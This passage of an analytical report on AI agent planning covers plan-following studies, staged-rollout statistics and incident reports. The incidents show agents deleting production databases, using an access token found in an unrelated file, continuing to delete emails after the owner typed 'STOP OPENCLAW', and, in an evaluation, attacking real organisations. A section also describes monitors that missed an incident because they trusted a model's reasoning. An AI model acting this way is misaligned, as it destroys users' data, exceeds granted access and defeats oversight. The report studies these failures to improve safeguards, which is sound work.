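Some of this decline is inevitable, because a plan counts as not followed if the agent skips even one step. If the agent skipped each step with the same probability, doubling the length of the plans would square the share of plans it followed. Going from 4–5 steps to 8–10 should then reduce that share from 32% to about 10% on Mind2Web and from 22% to about 5% on the software bugs, which is close to the actual results. The decline was steeper on the other two, so agents may also have lost track of the longer plans there, or the longer plans may have belonged to harder tasks.

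The measurements are rough. On a sample of 100 household runs, the program's results agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as little. Whether an agent followed a plan is apparently often a matter of opinion, at least when the plan is written in ordinary language.

Oota and colleagues also tested programs that control the order of the work instead of leaving it to the agent. One splits a task into smaller goals and hands them out in turn. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 84% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. Following the plan may not account for all of the improvement, because such a program also changes how the agent divides up the work and how often it calls the model.

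They also had a model rate the household plans for quality. Its ratings had almost no correlation with success (between −0.06 and 0.18), even when a program controlled the order of the work. Most of the ratings were high, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, a critic's high rating would have been a poor reason to expect a plan to work. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a plan's quality separately from how closely the agent followed it.

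In the Waypoint study, agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plan modes. Most of the broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. This is worrying for the clinic, where the agent could skip the step that compares the number of appointments. Requiring the agent to record evidence for each condition it could check probably helped, but Waypoint also changed the plans, and the number of commitments was small. Waypoint plans also took longer to carry out, averaging 22 minutes compared with 15.

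An agent sometimes shouldn't follow an approved plan exactly. If the "test" credentials open a table of real patient records, the agent should stop, regardless of what step 3 requires. But a person who approved the original plan hasn't approved its replacement. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence change. Terraform's saved plans apply the same idea more strictly, because the approved file determines which changes Terraform will attempt.

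### How much a first stage can reveal

A staged rollout can expose a fault that no description mentions and no reviewer noticed, provided that enough users encounter it. If a fault affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n users is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A rollout stage of 1,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000, so it misses more than a third of such faults.

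| Users in the stage | Fault affects 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a trial with no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures among n users is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After such a trial, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the clinic moves one doctor's 300 appointments and none goes wrong, up to 1% of all appointments could still be at risk, or 60 out of a total of 6,000.

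These calculations assume that one failure is enough for somebody to notice the fault. This is reasonable if an appointment vanishes, but not if some requests fail anyway. Suppose 1% of bookings normally fail and the new server raises this to 1.1%. Among 1,000 bookings, that means about 11 failures instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 163,000 bookings on each server.

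The first users also have to resemble the rest. If the clinic starts with its children's doctor, it won't find a fault that affects only patients born before 1950. Volunteers may be more skilled or more careful than other users. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared coding sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from who they were and what they were working on.

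Assigning users to the new version at random avoids this, as long as a similar group stays on the old version at the same time. Google's guide to canarying warns against comparing results before and after a change, because traffic and many other things can also change. The clinic would learn little from comparing a quiet Saturday on the new server with a normal Monday on the old one.

### Faults that a small stage misses

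Adding users to a stage doesn't help if the damage takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. The clinic's reminders go out the day before an appointment, so a trial that ends after an afternoon could finish before any patient gets a duplicate. A one-week trial would miss a disk that fills up over six weeks. Engineers therefore have to anticipate such delays when they choose how long a stage should last.

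A small trial can miss faults that depend on scale. In a simple model of a queue, the average time to handle a request is s/(1 − u), where s is the time on an idle server and u is the share of its capacity in use. If the clinic's twenty doctors together use 95% of the new server's capacity on Monday, requests will take 20 times as long as on an idle server. A trial with one doctor would use about 5%, and requests would take only 1.05 times as long. A better test would send artificial bookings to the new server at Monday's rate before any patient depends on it.

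A staged rollout gives no protection against an action that does all its damage the first time it runs, such as emptying the live tables at step 3. Before starting a stage, the clinic needs to check which actions affect only the people in that stage. Wiping the old server affects everyone, so it should wait until after the last stage.

A rollout stage can also pass because people watch the wrong thing. *InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on infrastructure work and found missing cleanup or other unfinished work in all 18 configurations, including after work that would pass a simple availability check. At the clinic, the new server might answer every request while the old reminder service keeps sending texts.

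Operators have published more advice about canary releases than measurements of them. Microsoft published some measurements in its 2020 account of Gandalf, a system that monitors software updates as they spread through its Azure cloud and stops those that seem to cause faults. It reported that over 18 months Gandalf caught 100% of bad updates to one part of Azure and 99.8% of those to another, and that more than 92% of its alarms were correct. Microsoft based the 100% figure on the absence of major outages caused by bad updates in that part of Azure, so Gandalf may have missed updates that caused smaller faults nobody traced to them.

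Azure can spread an update across a great many similar machines, while the clinic has only one database to move. The clinic could move one doctor at a time, but the old and new databases would then have to run side by side for weeks, and somebody would have to make sure that the phone desk always writes to the right one. This would make the plan longer and add the assumption that the two databases never hold conflicting records of an appointment.

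## Incident reports: which assumption was false

When an agent destroys something important, the owner sometimes publishes an account within days. Unlike the success rates in most experiments, such accounts can show which assumption was false. The six cases below date from December 2025 to July 2026. In them, "production" means the live system that customers use, and "staging" means a separate copy for trying out changes.

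### Mistaking the live system for a disposable one

An incident similar to step 3 of the clinic's plan happened in late July 2026. Antipov (2026) describes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure unsupervised. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a structure. The command needs a scratch database, called a shadow database, to replay old changes. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

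The agent had given the live database's address as the shadow database's. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users and reviews, but the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

Antipov recommends dry runs as a protection, but in this case the harmful command was itself a way of planning a change. A check is harmless only if it does not change the live system, and somebody has to verify that too. Prisma's documentation contained a warning against using one address for both databases, but the tool did not enforce it. Madden, whose post promotes a new version of Prisma that does not use a shadow database, blames such accidents on the tools rather than the agents.

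A missing file caused a similar mix-up in February. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a new website alongside DataTalks.Club, his course platform. He had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

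He then copied the old Terraform files to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and switched to `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. The old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted it, along with two and a half years of students' work. The command would have been right with the state file that the old one replaced. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for approval, but the command ran with automatic approval.

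The agent had earlier advised keeping the two projects separate. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### What a permission covers

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file.

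Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The project's rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't asked for, but nothing enforced this. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

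Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access possible. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access and concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious. Two of the three limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token created to manage production's web domains, and limited to production, might still have been able to delete production's data.

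Permissions also matter in the Amazon case, though the two sides agree on much less. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, the agent had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the *Financial Times* report relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

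Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because permissions determine what an agent can do, not what it tries to do. Amazon acknowledges the false assumption about the role. It remains unclear what the agent assumed about the system it was working on, so this case is weaker evidence about planning than the others. Amazon now requires a second person to review production access.

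### Backups and second chances

Deleting a database does much less harm if there is a separate copy. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so one command deleted both. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning car rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

Crane was also wrong to believe that nothing newer had survived. Railway kept further copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that the company had recovered the data.

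A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. A reviewer who had used only the website could have reasonably believed that the agent's action was reversible and approved it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

Grigorev's nightly snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it.

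That is a good test of whether a backup works, but it wouldn't have revealed the original problem, because the snapshots were presumably fine every night until the database was deleted. Someone has to delete a practice database to find out whether its snapshots survive. The clinic would need to know this before step 3, not just before it wipes the old server at step 10.

### A trial inbox and a real one

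Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, first tried the AI agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This worked for weeks. In February 2026 she tried it on her real inbox, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

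Yue says that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the session to make room for more, and that the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval in the process. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows messages Yue sent from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer to shut it down.

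If Yue is right, the fault depended on the size of the inbox, so another month of trials on the toy inbox wouldn't have revealed it. An afternoon of testing on a copy of the full inbox would have been more informative.

The approval rule was also in the text that the agent could lose. If OpenClaw's permissions had let it read emails but not delete them, losing the rule would have done no harm. PocketOS had the same weakness, since its protection against destructive commands was a set of written instructions.

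Yue wasn't sure of the cause. She had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to "be proactive" and wondered whether she had missed one.

### A rehearsal that was not isolated

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems by having them break into fictional companies inside a closed environment. These tests are safe only if the environment really is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of the tests had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and one model also published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

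The people running the tests assumed that the environment was isolated, and neither company had checked this carefully enough. The models' role is harder to describe, but Anthropic said in July that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. If so, this is another case of confusing a live system with a test one.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because the explanation was based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack,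 the model went ahead much less often.

Correcting the assumption about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 changed little when its assumption about which system this was was corrected. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment in the other five cases. The PocketOS agent might well have left the volume alone if it had known that production used it, but that is a guess.

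A third model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

### Choosing a check afterwards

For each case it is easy to name a check that could have exposed the false assumption in time.

| Case | Protection in place | Check that could have exposed the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Personal website, July 2026 | A warning in the documentation | Compare the shadow database's address with the live one |
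| DataTalks.Club | Nightly snapshots | Read the list of what Terraform will destroy |
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent | Look up which environments use the volume |
| Amazon | Approval requests by default | List what the engineer's role permits |
| OpenClaw | Weeks of trials and an instruction to ask first | Try a copy of the full inbox |
| Anthropic | An environment that was meant to be closed | Try to reach an outside address from inside it |

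Except for the inbox trial, each of these checks involves looking up one fact about the real system, and most would take a few minutes. That makes the accidents look more avoidable in hindsight than they were. Suppose the clinic's plan rests on 60 such facts, each taking five minutes to look up. Nobody would know before the move which one mattered, so all 60 would need checking, which would take five hours.

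The checks that people recommend after an accident, such as human approval, might also have failed. Grigorev saw the agent announce that it would use `terraform destroy` and let it continue because the idea "looked logical". He would probably have approved a request that showed only the command, so he needed to see the list of items it would destroy.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A critic that accepts the planner's description of the situation without checking it can make the same mistake. The results for the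 new monitors may overstate how well they work, since Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

These incident reports don't give a false-alarm rate. A rule that blocks every deletion would have saved PocketOS's database but would also have stopped Grigorev's agent from removing the real duplicates.

### What the reports leave out

Incident reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That is roughly one accident per 5,000 tasks if agents did a million comparable tasks in the period covered, and one per five million if they did a billion.

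Anthropic's July review at least gives a total, reporting failures in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But those 141,006 were runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, so the failure rate among runs with an open connection may have been far higher. The count was also incomplete, because the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

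Recreating the situation and running it many times gives a better estimate of a rate. In Anthropic's recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real environment.

People rarely report failures they prevented. Grigorev prevented one at the start of his evening, when he saw the list of new items and cancelled the command before it finished. If the trouble had ended there, he would probably not have written about it, and nobody else would know that reading the list had helped. Every case is in the table because its protections failed, so the table can't show how often written rules or approval requests work.

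Incident reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions. People notice a missing database or inbox within minutes. But if the clinic's move lost a few of the phone desk's bookings, patients would arrive to find they had no appointment, and the staff might blame a clerk. Reports therefore probably overstate the share of failures that are sudden and total, and understate the share that are latent, which are the ones plan checking most needs to catch.

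The details also change in retelling. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted all the backups, although Railway had copies elsewhere. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the Railway token as a key for Amazon's cloud, which would mean the problem lay in Amazon's permissions, not Railway's. Yue's agent "attempted to delete" emails according to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, deleted hundreds according to Windows Central, and deleted the "entire inbox" according to a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026). The July database case is the least well supported. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* cites a Reddit post and two blogs, one of which dates the accident to early August.

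First-hand accounts are better on such details, but they come from interested parties. Crane had contacted lawyers before publishing, Railway and Prisma were promoting safer versions of their products, and Amazon sells Kiro. Crane also presents the agent's written "confession" as proof of why it deleted the volume. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and Anthropic had to retract a conclusion it had drawn from similar evidence. The command, the token and the time of the deletion are more reliable, because Railway could compare them with its own logs.
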